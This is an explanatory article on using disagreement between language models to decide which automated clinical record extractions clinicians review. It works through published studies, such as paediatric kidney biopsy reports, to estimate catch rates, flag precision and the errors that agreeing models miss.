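# Using model disagreement to choose which automated clinical text extractions a clinician should check

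## What does it mean for models to disagree about a clinical record?

Clinical text extraction converts free-text medical records, such as pathology reports and clinic letters, into structured data. For example, a pathologist describes a tumour in a few paragraphs of prose, but a cancer registry needs the tumour's size and stage in separate columns. Trained staff have long done this conversion by hand, and hospitals and research groups now also use language models for it. The models make mistakes, and clinicians do not have time to check every value. One method of choosing which values they check is to run two or more models on the same record and send a clinician the values on which the models differ.

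Several groups depend on the resulting data. Lee, Vaid and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate Data Extraction From Surgical Pathology Reports*, mention two large American cancer databases, the Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results program and the National Cancer Database, which researchers need to study rare cancers. The registrars who maintain such databases follow detailed collection standards that change constantly. Inside a hospital, auditors use extracted data to check the quality of care, and care teams use them to see a patient's stage, risk of recurrence or eligibility for a trial. The same mistake has different consequences in these settings. For example, a wrong tumour size makes a registry's statistics slightly less accurate, but a care team may act on it.

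### One report, four fields

Suppose that a pathologist writes this (invented) report on a kidney biopsy:

> Clinical details: kidney transplant, rising creatinine, acute rejection suspected. Microscopy: two cores of cortex, containing 11 and 7 glomeruli. Tubular atrophy and interstitial fibrosis affect about 30% of the cortex. Staining for BK virus is positive. Conclusion: BK virus nephropathy.

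Glomeruli are the kidney's filtering units, and atrophy and fibrosis are signs of lasting damage. A researcher wants to extract four items, called fields, from the report. The transplant field is yes or no, and the number of glomeruli is a count. Chronic damage is a category (none, mild, moderate or severe), with damage to 26 to 50% of the cortex defined as "moderate". The final diagnosis is free text. The correct values are yes, 18, moderate and BK virus nephropathy.

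*A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (Vijayaraghavan, Kawatra and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list of nine fields for children's kidney biopsies at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, with rules for filling them in. One rule treats any mention of rejection, even "no rejection", as a sign that the kidney is a transplant.

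A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, which lets it respond to written instructions. For extraction, the instruction (the prompt) contains the report, a question about each field, usually the rules, and sometimes a few worked examples. The model returns a value for each field. A wrong count looks the same as a right one, so the output alone gives a reader little reason to doubt it.

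To measure how often a model is wrong, researchers compare its answers with a reference standard, or gold standard, which is the set of answers people give after reading a sample of the records themselves. Lee and colleagues had two reviewers answer 12 questions about each of 84 thyroid cancer reports and put the same questions to a small language model. The reviewers gave the same answer to 999 of the 1,008 questions. The model matched one reviewer on 896 and the other on 903, about 89% in each case. When asked for tumour size, it often gave the measurement of something else in the report, such as the whole thyroid lobe. The model was an early one and newer models may do much better, but researchers score them the same way. A reference standard can also contain errors, because people misread reports too.

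### Two kinds of difference

The 89% in the thyroid study measures agreement between a model and people. A reference mismatch occurs when the model's answer differs from the reference standard. Model disagreement, by contrast, occurs when two or more models give different answers for the same field, whatever the right answer is.

If an 85th thyroid report arrived tomorrow, it would have no reference answers, so nobody could tell whether the model's answers mismatched the reference standard. A person would first have to label the report, which is the work that automatic extraction should save. But anyone could run a second model on this report, or on any other new record, and see within a minute or so where the two models differed.

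Data managers distinguished discrepancies from errors long before language models. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out that counting errors requires a gold standard. Without one, a difference between two datasets is only a discrepancy, since nobody can tell which value is wrong. They add that agreement may correlate with accuracy but does not measure it, and that the two can differ widely.

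A hospital can use disagreement between models to choose which unlabelled records its reviewers should check. It can find out how well this works only on a labelled sample, by counting where the extractions don't match the labels. It then has to assume that new records resemble the sample.

### Four outcomes when two models read one field

The primary model's answer goes into the database unless a reviewer changes it. A second model serves as a comparison. When the two differ, the system flags the field (or the whole report) for human review, and the flagged items form the review queue. When they agree, the system usually records the answer without human review, which is called auto-acceptance. In the table, each field of the invented report has a different outcome.

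| Field | Correct value | Primary model | Second model | Outcome | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | yes | yes | yes | both right | no |
| Number of glomeruli | 18 | 18 | 11 | one right | yes |
| Chronic damage | moderate | mild | severe | both wrong, different answers | yes |
| Diagnosis | BK virus nephropathy | acute rejection | acute rejection | both wrong, same answer | no |

The second model counted the glomeruli in only one of the two cores. The reviewer who opens that flag spends a minute only to find that the primary model's answer is correct. If the primary model had missed a core instead, the same flag would have caught an error. For chronic damage, the models gave different wrong answers, so a reviewer who just picked the better one would still record a wrong value. For the diagnosis, both models copied what the referring doctor suspected instead of what the pathologist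 concluded. Because their answers match, nothing is flagged and the wrong diagnosis enters the database. This is an agreed error, the only one of the four outcomes in which a wrong value goes unflagged.

When two models give the same wrong answer, only a reference standard can reveal the error. In the Great Ormond Street study, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues compared two models with human labels on 3,600 values and classed 1,296 of them as cases for review. By their count, both models had given the same wrong answer on 504 of those. Some of these answers were probably correct, because the small model that judged whether free-text answers matched was unreliable on diagnoses. Without the human labels, model disagreement could not have flagged any of the 504 for review, since the two models agreed on them.

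The type of field limits how models can agree or disagree. A yes/no field has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong will agree, and the error will go undetected, unless one of them leaves the field blank. A count can be wrong in many ways, so two mistaken models are more likely to give different numbers. In free text, two correct answers can be worded differently. "BK virus nephropathy" and "polyomavirus nephropathy" name the same disease, but a program that compares them letter by letter will flag them as a disagreement.

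### Measuring a flag

Take 100 fields for which a reference standard exists. The two models agree on 80 of them and differ on 20.

| | Primary model right | Primary model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree (accepted) | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Models differ (flagged) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of the primary model's errors that the system flags. Here the primary model makes 14 errors and the system flags 10 of them, so the catch rate is 10/14, or 71%. Flag precision is the share of flagged items on which the primary model is wrong, 10/20, or 50%. The error among accepted values is the share of auto-accepted answers that are wrong, 4/80, or 5%. In diagnostic testing, the catch rate is called the flag's sensitivity, and flag precision is called its positive predictive value.

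A fourth quantity, the residual error, is the share of all recorded values still wrong after review. If the reviewer corrected all 10 flagged errors and introduced none, 4 of the 100 values would still be wrong, so the residual error would be 4%, compared with 14% without review. If the reviewer instead checked 20 fields chosen at random, those fields would contain 2.8 errors on average.

No single measure is enough to judge a system. A system that flagged every field would have a catch rate of 100%, but its flag precision would be only 14%, the primary model's error rate, and the clinician would have to check everything. A very poor second model comes close to this because it disagrees with the primary model on nearly every field.

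The measures also require different data. Flag precision can be calculated from the review itself, because the clinician settles each flagged field and someone can count how often the primary model was wrong. The catch rate and the error among accepted values also depend on the 80 fields that nobody opened. If 20 of those 80 were wrong instead of 4, the queue would hold the same 20 items and flag precision would still be 50%. But the catch rate would be 10/30, or 33%, and a quarter of the accepted values would be wrong. People would have to label at least a sample of the agreed fields to tell these two situations apart.

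### Where the idea comes from

Clinical researchers compared independent readings of the same material for decades before anyone did it with language models. In double data entry, two people separately type the same paper form into a database, and a third person settles the differences. Garza and colleagues pooled error rates from studies published between 1978 and 2008 and estimated that 0.29% of fields contained errors after single entry and 0.14% after double entry. Few of those studies were controlled comparisons, so the figures give only a rough idea of how much the second typist reduces errors.

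*A comparison of error detection rates* (Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues, 2003) measured the share of errors that double entry catches, using 104,720 fields from the Japanese Registry of Renal Transplantation. The first typing left errors in 358 fields. A second typing by a different operator exposed 88.3% of the errors, but a second typing by the same operator exposed only 69.0%. Double entry misses an error when the second typing repeats it, and people evidently repeat their own slips more often than other people's. The more correlated two language models' errors are, the more the models resemble one operator typing twice rather than two operators. The study also tested having one person read the entries aloud while another followed on the form. Even with a different operator, this exposed only 59.5% of the errors, though it took 57.9 hours, compared with 74.8 for double entry.

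Chart abstraction, in which a person reads a medical record and decides what belongs in each field, is harder than typing data from a form. In Garza and colleagues' review, the pooled error rate for abstraction was 6.57%, more than twenty times the rate for single entry. Extracting data with a language model is the same kind of task as chart abstraction.

The Institute of Medicine's 1977 *Analysis* of American Medicare hospital records was an early large test of double abstraction. A trained field team re-abstracted the records of 4,745 hospital stays and compared the results with Medicare's data. The two sources matched on the patient's sex in 99.4% of cases but on the principal diagnosis in only 57.2%. The field team's diagnosis was the correct one in 35.7% of all cases and Medicare's in 2.3%. In 4.6% either diagnosis was acceptable, mostly because of legitimate differences in judgement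 about which of a patient's illnesses was the principal one, and in 0.2% neither was right. The 57.2% includes any stays for which both sources had the same wrong diagnosis, because the comparison could not detect shared errors.

The amount of disagreement also depended on how finely the Institute compared the diagnoses. Across fifteen groups of illness, agreement was 61.9% on the full four-digit code, 68.2% on the first three digits and 71.7% on broad categories. Anyone checking whether two models' diagnoses differ also has to choose how finely to compare them.

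Having two people abstract the same record is expensive, so research teams do it selectively. *Effect of a multi-component palliative care intervention on goals of care discussions* (2025) used two abstractors for the few fields chosen in advance as most likely to be misclassified, and a third person resolved the discrepancies. *Validating adverse events in administrative healthcare data in Ireland* (2025) had reviewers read 10% of the charts twice. A second reading by a language model costs very little, so teams instead need to ration the clinician's time for resolving disagreements.

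Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used the compiling of a patient record to illustrate a method for learning from several fallible observers when nobody knows the truth. The method starts with a provisional guess at the true answers, uses it to estimate how often each observer errs, revises the guess using those error rates, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. In its standard form, the model assumes that observers err independently, given the true answer. If two observers share a misreading, the method may therefore treat their agreement as evidence that they are right.

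The use of disagreement to choose cases comes from machine learning. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) studied a learner that can ask a teacher for the correct label of any example but should ask as few times as possible. The method trains a committee of models on the same labelled examples, then asks the teacher about a new example that half the committee classes as positive and half as negative. In the simplest case, the learner has to find a secret number between 0 and 1 by proposing numbers, and the teacher says whether the secret is higher or lower than each one. Past answers narrow the secret to an interval, so proposing a number outside it yields nothing new. A number that splits the committee must lie inside the interval, and the best such number cuts it in half. In this game and in a simple neural network, the error fell exponentially with the number of questions.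 With randomly chosen questions it fell much more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to their number.

The purpose there was to train a better model with few labels, whereas a review queue is meant to correct particular values in particular records. Seung and colleagues also assumed that the teacher is always right and that the true rule is one the learner could adopt. Under those assumptions, if every rule still consistent with the past answers gives the same label to a new example, that label is correct. Agreement between two language models on a diagnosis does not guarantee that the diagnosis is correct, because the correct reading of the report may be one that neither model produces.

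## How is disagreement turned into a list of outputs for a clinician to check?

To build a review queue, a team first decides which fields to extract and writes rules for filling them in. It runs the models separately on every record, converts their answers to a common form and compares them field by field. It then decides which differences a clinician should check, and in what order. The clinician reads the source text, decides the correct value for each flagged field and records it. The team's choices determine how long the queue is and which errors it includes.

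The Great Ormond Street kidney biopsy study followed most of these steps, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues published counts detailed enough to work out how many errors a clinician could catch by checking its queue.

### Fixing the fields and running the models

Patient records could not leave the hospital's own computers, which lacked the graphics chips that usually run language models, and clinicians had little time for labelling. The team therefore tested five small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on a standard hospital laptop with 16 GB of memory. They aimed for at least 80% accuracy and a running time of no more than two days.

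The team began with seven fields from a consultant pathologist and expanded the list to nine after reading 100 reports. Two fields record whether the biopsy contains cortex and medulla, the kidney's outer and inner layers. Three are counts of glomeruli: the total, those scarred throughout, and those scarred in part. The other four record whether the glomeruli are abnormal in any other way, how much chronic damage there is, whether the kidney is a transplant, and the final diagnosis.

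Many of the rules deal with what a report leaves out. Under the guidelines, if a report mentions neither cortex nor medulla, the reader assumes that cortex is present and medulla is not. Without such a rule, two models could read the report equally well and still give different answers. Revising the rules late takes a lot of work because any change to the fields means relabelling the reports already done, which the team did twice.

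A mistake in the guidelines given to both models could lead them to the same wrong answer, and their agreement would hide the error. One published extract from the hospital's guideline sheet swaps two parts of the kidney, describing the cortex as the inside and the medulla as the outside. The shortened wording for the prompt omits this description, so the mistake probably did no harm.

The team labelled a random 400 of the 2,111 reports as its reference standard. These included the 100 reports used to develop the fields, so the accuracy figures may be slightly too high. The team tested each model with and without the guidelines, and with and without two invented worked examples. With both the guidelines and the examples, Google's Gemma 2 scored 84.3% and Meta's Llama 3.2 scored 83.4%, and the team looked for disagreements between these two. They took 36.6 and 35.2 seconds per report, so running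 one after the other on all 2,111 reports would take about 42 hours, just within the two-day limit.

Each model has to work without seeing the other's answers, because otherwise the second may copy the first. Human coders follow the same principle. In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, two groups worked separately from the same written guidelines.

The models also have to return answers that a program can read. The Great Ormond Street team asked for JSON, a format that pairs each field name with a value, and treated all the answers in an unreadable output as blank. In the chosen settings, Gemma and Llama produced three unreadable outputs between them. Two versions of another model, Phi-3.5, worked for more than 300 reports and then produced incoherent text for the rest. If one of these had been the second model, the two models would have appeared to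 disagree on almost every field in every later report.

Software can prevent most failures of this kind. In *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026) used a model to extract data from 30 German outpatient reports on multiple sclerosis. When they described the desired table in plain language, the model misnamed 113 columns across 30 outputs. When they used the model provider's built-in function for structured output, it misnamed none.

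### When do two answers count as different?

The simplest rule is exact match, which counts two answers as agreeing only if they are identical. This works for a yes/no field or a count, and Great Ormond Street used it for both. For names and phrases it produces many false alarms, which teams can reduce by telling the models which wording to use. Poser and colleagues' models often gave a type of drug where the team wanted the name of the active substance. After the team specified this in the prompt, errors on the patient's current treatment fell from 9–14 per model to 2.

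Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026), in *From API to Action*, measured how much wording alone can inflate disagreement. They used text from a public trial registry, not patient records, covering 67 trials of a Parkinson's disease treatment that passes a weak electric current through the scalp. Four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, received the same prompt and extracted whether the trial used brain stimulation, what type, whether it was non-invasive, which part of the brain it targeted, and the strength and length of each session. One author, an expert in brain stimulation, labelled all 67 trials, and a second separately labelled 20 of them and gave the same answers.

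Under exact match, pairs of models agreed on the type of stimulation in 96.4% of cases but on the anatomical target in only 48.6%. The models were mostly finding the right target but naming it differently, for example "M1" and "primary motor cortex". Against the expert's labels, their average accuracy was 95.5% for targets and ranged from 93.7% to 98.9% across the four non-numeric fields. Using exact-match disagreement as a warning sign would therefore make the targets look unreliable when most were correct.

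A list made after the first comparison matched every wording to a standard name, and agreement on the 33 trials that named a target rose from 48.6% to 93.9%. If a clinician checked only the trials where an average pair of models named different targets, the number to check would fall from about 17 to 2. The typical model was wrong on about 3 of the 33, so most of the answers in the 17 trials would have been correct. Another comparison of four models, *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, likewise found that scoring by exact match substantially understated their accuracy.

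A list of synonyms is easy to inspect, and its gaps are fairly safe. If a new record contains a wording that isn't on the list, the program reports a difference and a person checks it. Young and colleagues built their list from wordings that had already appeared in their 67 trials, but such a list needs updating as new wordings appear.

Better matching can't reveal an error that all the models share. One of the 67 trials combined the scalp treatment with deep brain stimulation, which requires surgically implanted electrodes. All four models classed the trial as non-invasive, even though each quoted the sentence mentioning the implant.

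#### Dates and numbers

A team needs to convert numbers to common units before comparing them. Young and colleagues converted session lengths to minutes and currents to milliamperes. A team may also allow a tolerance for dates and measurements. Poser and colleagues ignored differences of up to a month between a model's date and the reference date, because doctors write things like "in spring 2022" and a month would not distort the study's statistics. They applied this tolerance when reviewing 36 answers that differed from the reference standard, and found that only 8 were real errors of content. A one-month tolerance would be far too loose for a field such as the date of an operation in a study of complications.

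Tolerances can give inconsistent results when there are more than two answers. With a tolerance of one month, 1 January matches 25 January, and 25 January matches 20 February, but 1 January does not match 20 February. Whether the three dates agree then depends on which pairs the program compares. Converting each date to a calendar quarter avoids this problem, because dates match only if they fall in the same quarter, but it counts 31 March and 1 April as a disagreement.

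#### Blanks

One model may answer "no" where another answers "not documented". *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) shows how much of a review queue can come from this one distinction. The study gave the same small OpenAI model three differently worded prompts and compared the results on 6,500 American hospital discharge summaries. Seventeen fields allowed three answers: "yes", "no" and "not documented". "No" meant that the doctor had explicitly ruled something out, and "not documented" meant that the summary didn't mention it.

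The prompts produced 24,523 disagreements on these fields. Only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no", while 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented" and 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented". When Murin merged "no" and "not documented" into one answer, 7,688 disagreements remained.

These disagreements came from changing the prompt, but the distinction also matters when comparing models. Murin also gave the same prompts to a larger model from the same family and measured its agreement with the small one using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The typical kappa was between 0.32 and 0.43 with three answers, and about 0.7 after merging. Murin had no human labels, so the study can't show which answers were right.

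Whether to merge "no" and "not documented" depends on how the data will be used. A researcher counting patients with kidney injury may not care whether a doctor ruled it out or never mentioned it, but an auditor checking the quality of the notes may. A team can also keep all three values in the database and merge these two only for the comparison, which shortens the queue but leaves any confusion between them uncorrected.

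"Unknown" answers need a separate rule. When asked whether one of Young and colleagues' trials used brain stimulation, three models answered "unknown" and Llama correctly answered "yes". A queue based on disagreement between two of those three models would count their matching "unknown" answers as agreement and leave the trial out. Sending every "unknown" answer to a clinician would include it.

Models can also disagree when they choose from a fixed list of answers. Murin's models also chose the main reason for admission from 47 categories. Given the same prompt, the small and large models chose different categories for nearly half of the summaries. Some categories overlapped, such as "other cardiac" and "cardiac valve disease", and catch-all categories caused much of the disagreement between prompts. A team could save more review time by redesigning such a field than by changing the models.

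#### A model as judge

Final diagnoses are too varied for a short list of synonyms, so the Great Ormond Street team used another language model as a judge to compare them. The team's prompt described the judge as an expert on kidney biopsies and instructed it to answer only true or false to whether two phrases described "equivalent or similar concepts". The team had first tried a program that scores the similarity of two phrases, but could not find a cut-off that worked because synonyms with no words in common scored too low and contradictory phrases that looked alike scored too high.

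The judge was wrong on 28 of 300 comparisons, or about 9%. In a separate test on 147 pairs, swapping the order of the phrases changed its verdict in 6.1% of cases. Its mistakes on test pairs included treating different grades of rejection as the same and confusing rejection caused by T cells with rejection caused by antibodies. Wrongly calling two answers different wastes a reviewer's time, but wrongly calling them the same removes the flag, so the primary model's answer enters the database unchecked.

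It is also unclear which model produced the published verdicts. The judge is a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters in the paper's methods section, but one with 3 billion on the project's code page, gosh-dre's *Resource-Constrained Annotation Workflows for Paediatric Histopathology Reports*. The sample commands on that page use Gemma as the judge, to avoid downloading another model. Either judge may be biased, because language models tend to favour text from their own family, and the answers being compared include some from both Gemma and Llama.

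The largest problem arose when the team compared Gemma's answer, Llama's answer and the human label together. The judge compared each pair separately, and its verdicts were not transitive. Suppose the label is "no rejection, chronic changes", Gemma answers "no rejection" and Llama answers "chronic changes". The judge may rate each model's answer as similar to the label but rate the two answers as different from each other.

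Gemma was right on 88.5% of diagnoses when scored alone against the labels, but appeared to be right on only 7.3% in the three-way comparison. The paper gives a "disagreement" rate of 96.8% for diagnosis and 71.8% for chronic damage, but both rates include cases where the two models gave the same wrong answer. The team read the flagged cases and found that many contained answers that meant the same thing.

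The pathologist originally proposed a coded diagnosis, which a program could have compared exactly. The team switched to free text to keep details such as the grade of rejection. It now suggests putting the grade and the disease in separate fields, which would keep the detail and make each part easier to compare.

### From differing fields to a queue

Some differences matter more than others, so the Great Ormond Street team gave each field a weight from 1 to 3. Five fields had a weight of 3: the diagnosis, transplant status, the total number of glomeruli, the number scarred throughout, and whether glomeruli were otherwise abnormal. The fields for chronic damage, cortex and medulla had a weight of 2, and the number of partly scarred glomeruli had a weight of 1.

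The team also set a threshold for sending a whole report to a clinician. The system flags a report if the two models differ on more than 32% of its fields, which means at least three of the nine. The team chose this threshold because three of the nine fields caused most of the errors.

The weights appear to play no part in this calculation. The paper explains the threshold only by the number of fields, and the command on gosh-dre's code page takes the threshold as a single number, with no setting for weights. A report on which the models differ about the diagnosis and the transplant therefore passes without review, while a report with three minor differences goes to a clinician.

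Using the weights in the same formula would not solve this. The nine weights add up to 22, so the weighted share would be the total weight of the differing fields divided by 22. The table compares the two calculations.

| Fields on which the models differ | Unweighted share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1/9 = 0.11 | 3/22 = 0.14 |
| Diagnosis, transplant | 2/9 = 0.22 | 6/22 = 0.27 |
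| Diagnosis, transplant, partly scarred glomeruli | 3/9 = 0.33 | 7/22 = 0.318 |
| Cortex, medulla, partly scarred glomeruli | 3/9 = 0.33 | 5/22 = 0.23 |

With a threshold of 0.32, the weighted version rightly drops the report with three minor differences. But it still misses the report with two major differences, as well as the report in the third row, which the unweighted version flags. Any average lets agreement on minor fields offset a difference on the diagnosis. A simpler remedy is to flag every difference on the most important fields.

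Flagging whole reports and flagging single fields also find different errors. A clinician who rereads an entire flagged report may notice a wrong value on which the models agreed. A field-level queue would not include that value. But a report-level threshold leaves differences unchecked in every report that falls below it. Across the 400 reports, the models differed on an average of about two fields per report, and a report needed three to be flagged.

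With more than two models, a team has to decide what counts as disagreement. Poser and colleagues ran three models and recorded any answer that at least two of them gave. A team at a cancer registry in British Columbia used voting among six. Voting can improve the recorded answers. In Poser and colleagues' study, the majority answer differed from the reference standard 36 times, compared with 52 for the best single model. But only 3 of the 540 values had no majority, so a clinician who checked just those would have missed all 36 mismatches, including the 8 real errors. Flagging every value without a unanimous vote would give the clinician more to check and a better chance of catching them.

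The last decision is how to order the flagged items, which matters most when reviewers may not get through them all. The Great Ormond Street team sorted values by weight and singled out 15 reports with six to nine disagreements for immediate attention. In the worst cases, a model had often returned nothing. These blank outputs are worth finding, but rerunning the model may fix them without a clinician. If they go to the top of the queue, the clinician may spend the first hour on technical faults.

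### What the reviewer sees and records

A reviewer needs to see the passage that supports each answer, because searching a long report takes time, and the Great Ormond Street reports averaged 854 words. The team built one screen that shows the relevant sections of a report beside the fields, and another that shows the two models' answers side by side, with a space for comments.

A model can also supply the passage itself. In *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care*, a model sorted 219 entries from German nursing records under clinical indicators and quoted the original text each time. Experts still rejected 35 of its suggestions. A quotation helps a reviewer check an answer, but the answer can still be wrong, as the trial with implanted electrodes also showed.

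Teams can hide which model gave which answer, so that a reviewer does not simply trust the model with the better reputation. In the oncology imaging study, two senior oncologists reviewed cases in which the best model disagreed with the human coders, without knowing which answer came from the model.

The Great Ormond Street team recommends that reviewers write down the correct answer and which model was wrong. Over many reports, these notes reveal recurring mistakes that a change to the guidelines could prevent. The team can also use them to calculate flag precision, as long as the system doesn't overwrite the models' original answers.

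Revising prompts using disagreement alone is possible but riskier. Murin found that one of the three prompts often gave different answers from the other two, and had a model rewrite it. After the rewrite, the targeted disagreements fell from 547 to 75. Without labels, however, nobody can tell whether the rewritten prompt became more accurate or just produces the same mistakes as the other two.

### How many errors the Great Ormond Street queue could catch

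The study covered 3,600 values, nine for each of 400 reports. Both models were right on 2,304 values, gave the same wrong answer on 504, and gave different wrong answers on 295. Only Gemma was right on 316, and only Llama was right on 181.

The paper marks 1,296 of these values for review, or 36%: 772 at high priority, 394 at medium and 130 at low. Without the labels, the queue would leave out the 504 errors on which the models agreed, leaving 792 values, or 22%.

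The next table shows what the results would be if Gemma were the primary model and a clinician reviewed every field on which the models differ. These results are calculated from the paper's counts; the paper does not report them.

| | Gemma right | Gemma wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree (accepted) | 2,304 | 504 | 2,808 |
| Models differ (flagged) | 316 | 476 | 792 |
| Total | 2,620 | 980 | 3,600 |

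Of the 980 errors, 476 are flagged, a catch rate of 49%, and 476 of the 792 flagged values are wrong, a flag precision of 60%. Of the values accepted without review, 18% would be wrong. Even if the clinician corrected every flagged error, 14% of all recorded values would still be wrong, compared with 27% without review.

The judge's inconsistency makes these figures unreliable. Gemma has 980 errors in the table, but the team counted only 567 when it scored Gemma alone. All 413 of the extra errors come from diagnosis and chronic damage, the two fields the judge compared. Some of the "errors" in the table are therefore correct answers, and some of the "disagreements" are differences in wording.

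The other seven fields do not have this problem because the team compared them by exact match. The published results include enough detail to recalculate most of the outcomes for each field. On transplant status, for example, Gemma made 105 errors, Llama made 106, and at least one of them was wrong on 121 reports, so both were wrong on 105 + 106 − 121 = 90 reports.

Leaving blanks aside, two wrong answers to a yes/no field always match, so the table gives an exact number of errors caught for those fields. Two wrong counts can differ, and the paper does not report how often they did for each field, so the table gives a range for counts.

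| Field | Gemma's errors | Llama's errors | Both wrong | Gemma's errors that the queue catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex present | 16 | 17 | 12 | 4 (25%) |
| Medulla present | 75 | 59 | 48 | 27 (36%) |
| Other abnormality of glomeruli | 101 | 109 | 50 | 51 (50%) |
| Transplant | 105 | 106 | 90 | 15 (14%) |
| Total glomeruli | 21 | 11 | 9 | 12 to 21 |
| Glomeruli scarred throughout | 50 | 51 | 20 | 30 to 50 |
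| Glomeruli scarred in part | 71 | 101 | 42 | 29 to 71 |
| All seven fields | 439 | 454 | 271 | 168 to 239 |

On the seven fields, the models differ on 351 to 422 of 2,800 values (13 to 15%). The queue is shorter and the data are cleaner than with nine fields, but the queue still contains only 38% to 54% of Gemma's errors. About half of the flagged values need a correction (flag precision is 48% to 57%). If the clinician corrected every error in the queue, 7 to 10% of all values would still be wrong, compared with 16% without review.

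The average also hides large differences between fields. Transplant status has the highest weight, yet the queue would catch only 15 of Gemma's 105 errors on it. Both models are wrong on the other 90 reports, compared with about 28 if their errors on this field were independent. A clinician who checked every flag would still leave 90 of the 400 reports with the wrong transplant status.

The team also tested a program that follows hand-written rules, which might be a better second reader than Llama for some fields. It takes 0.02 seconds per report. It was wrong about the medulla on only 11 reports, so it can share at most 11 of Gemma's 75 errors. Comparing it with Gemma would therefore catch at least 64 of them, or 85%, whereas comparing Llama with Gemma catches 27. On transplant status the program made 61 errors, so it would catch at least 44 of Gemma's 105. The team wrote the rules after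 reading some of these reports, so they may work less well elsewhere. The program was also too inaccurate to check every field. It counted the total number of glomeruli correctly in only 54% of reports, so using it for that field would flag nearly half of them. A team could therefore choose a different second reader for each field, and could use the rules instead of the model for fields where the rules are more accurate.

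## How many real errors does disagreement catch?

In the Great Ormond Street study, comparing two small models would have caught about half of the primary model's errors. In other studies, the share ranges from none to about four-fifths and depends heavily on how many values the system flags. Most of these studies used published papers instead of patient records, probably because papers are public and review teams have already extracted data from many of them by hand. Few of the studies report a catch rate, but several publish the counts needed to calculate one.

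### Two models reading the same papers

Khan, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, ran an early test with two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The models read 22 papers on ten prostate cancer trials and extracted 23 variables about the trials, their patients and their results. The papers came from a living systematic review, which is updated as new trials appear. The team developed its prompt on five of the papers and used the other 17 for the test.

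On the test papers, the two models gave the same answer in 342 of 391 cases, and 94% of those answers were correct. In the other 49 cases, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 50%. An answer was therefore far more likely to be wrong when the models disagreed. But the models agreed seven times as often as they disagreed, so the 6% of agreed answers that were wrong still came to about 21.

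With GPT-4-turbo as the primary model, about 29 of the 49 flags mark real errors, a precision of 59%. About 21 other errors go unflagged, so the catch rate is about 58%. With Claude 3 Opus as the primary model, 24 or 25 of the flags mark real errors, a precision of 50%, and the catch rate is about 54%. These figures are rough because they are calculated from rounded accuracies and only 45 to 50 errors. With that few errors, chance alone could move the catch rate by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

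On the five papers the team used to develop the prompt, 99% of the agreed answers were correct, compared with 94% on the test papers. A hospital that checks its agreed answers only on the records it used to write its prompt may therefore overestimate how safe auto-acceptance is.

Khan and colleagues also tried to shorten the queue by showing each model the other's answer in the 49 disputed cases and asking it to check again. The models then agreed on 25 of the 49, but only 76% of these new agreements were correct. Accepting them would cut the queue from 49 items to 24, but the reviewer would miss about six more wrong answers. If the reviewer corrected every error in the shorter queue, about 27 of the 391 values would still be wrong, compared with 21 if the reviewer did the same for all 49.

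Newer models make fewer errors, but two of them can still make the same error. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on eight papers about repeat knee ligament surgery in children and teenagers, with 48 fields to extract from each paper and 384 in all. A trainee surgeon graded every answer as correct, partially correct (for example, a correct average without the required range) or incorrect.

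Both models were fully correct on 315 fields. If a partially correct answer counts as an error, GPT-5.2 made 56 errors. Gemini received a different grade on 13 of them, so their answers must have differed and a comparison would have flagged them. Both models were partially correct on another 28, which the paper counts as agreements. Both were incorrect on the remaining 15, but the paper does not report how often they gave the same wrong answer. Disagreement therefore catches 23% of GPT-5.2's errors if all 15 pairs of answers matched and 50% if none did.

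The result also depends on what counts as an error. If partially correct answers count as correct, GPT-5.2 made only 25 errors, and the comparison would have caught at least 10 of them (40%). Most errors in this study were omitted details. A research team might tolerate those in a first draft, but a registry that needs complete entries could not.

The paper reports that at least one of the two models was fully correct on 365 of 384 fields (95.1%), but its breakdown adds up to 339 (88.3%). On the other 45 fields, a reviewer who only chose between the two models' answers could not have recorded a fully correct value.

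### Requiring more models to agree

A team can make auto-acceptance stricter by adding models and requiring more of them to give the same answer. *Beyond human gold standards* tested this on abstracts of rheumatology trials with several small models (under 10 billion parameters). The models had to decide whether the treatment was a drug and extract the number of patients randomized. When more models had to agree, the accepted answers were more accurate, but fewer abstracts reached the threshold.

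*How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* gives counts detailed enough to measure this trade-off. In February 2026, the team used four models (Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) to extract 22 fields from each of 91 papers about the use of AI in brain imaging. This produced 2,002 items, and 1,994 remained after the team set aside eight that all four models had marked "not reported".

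A program first compared the answers with one another. It treated a standard abbreviation and its full form as the same, but counted many other differences in wording as disagreement. The team then scored the answers against an expert reference standard twice, once by exact match and once by meaning, as judged by three reviewers.

All four models agreed on 910 items (45.6%). Of these unanimous answers, 129 (14.2%) did not exactly match the reference answer. The reviewers judged that 86 of the 129 meant the same as the reference, which leaves 43 wrong answers (4.7% of the 910).

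On 330 of the other items, three models agreed and one differed. On another 321, two models agreed and the other two differed from them and from each other. In both groups one answer leads, so a system could record it. The last 433 items had no leading answer because the models split two against two or all four differed, and a person would have to settle those under any rule.

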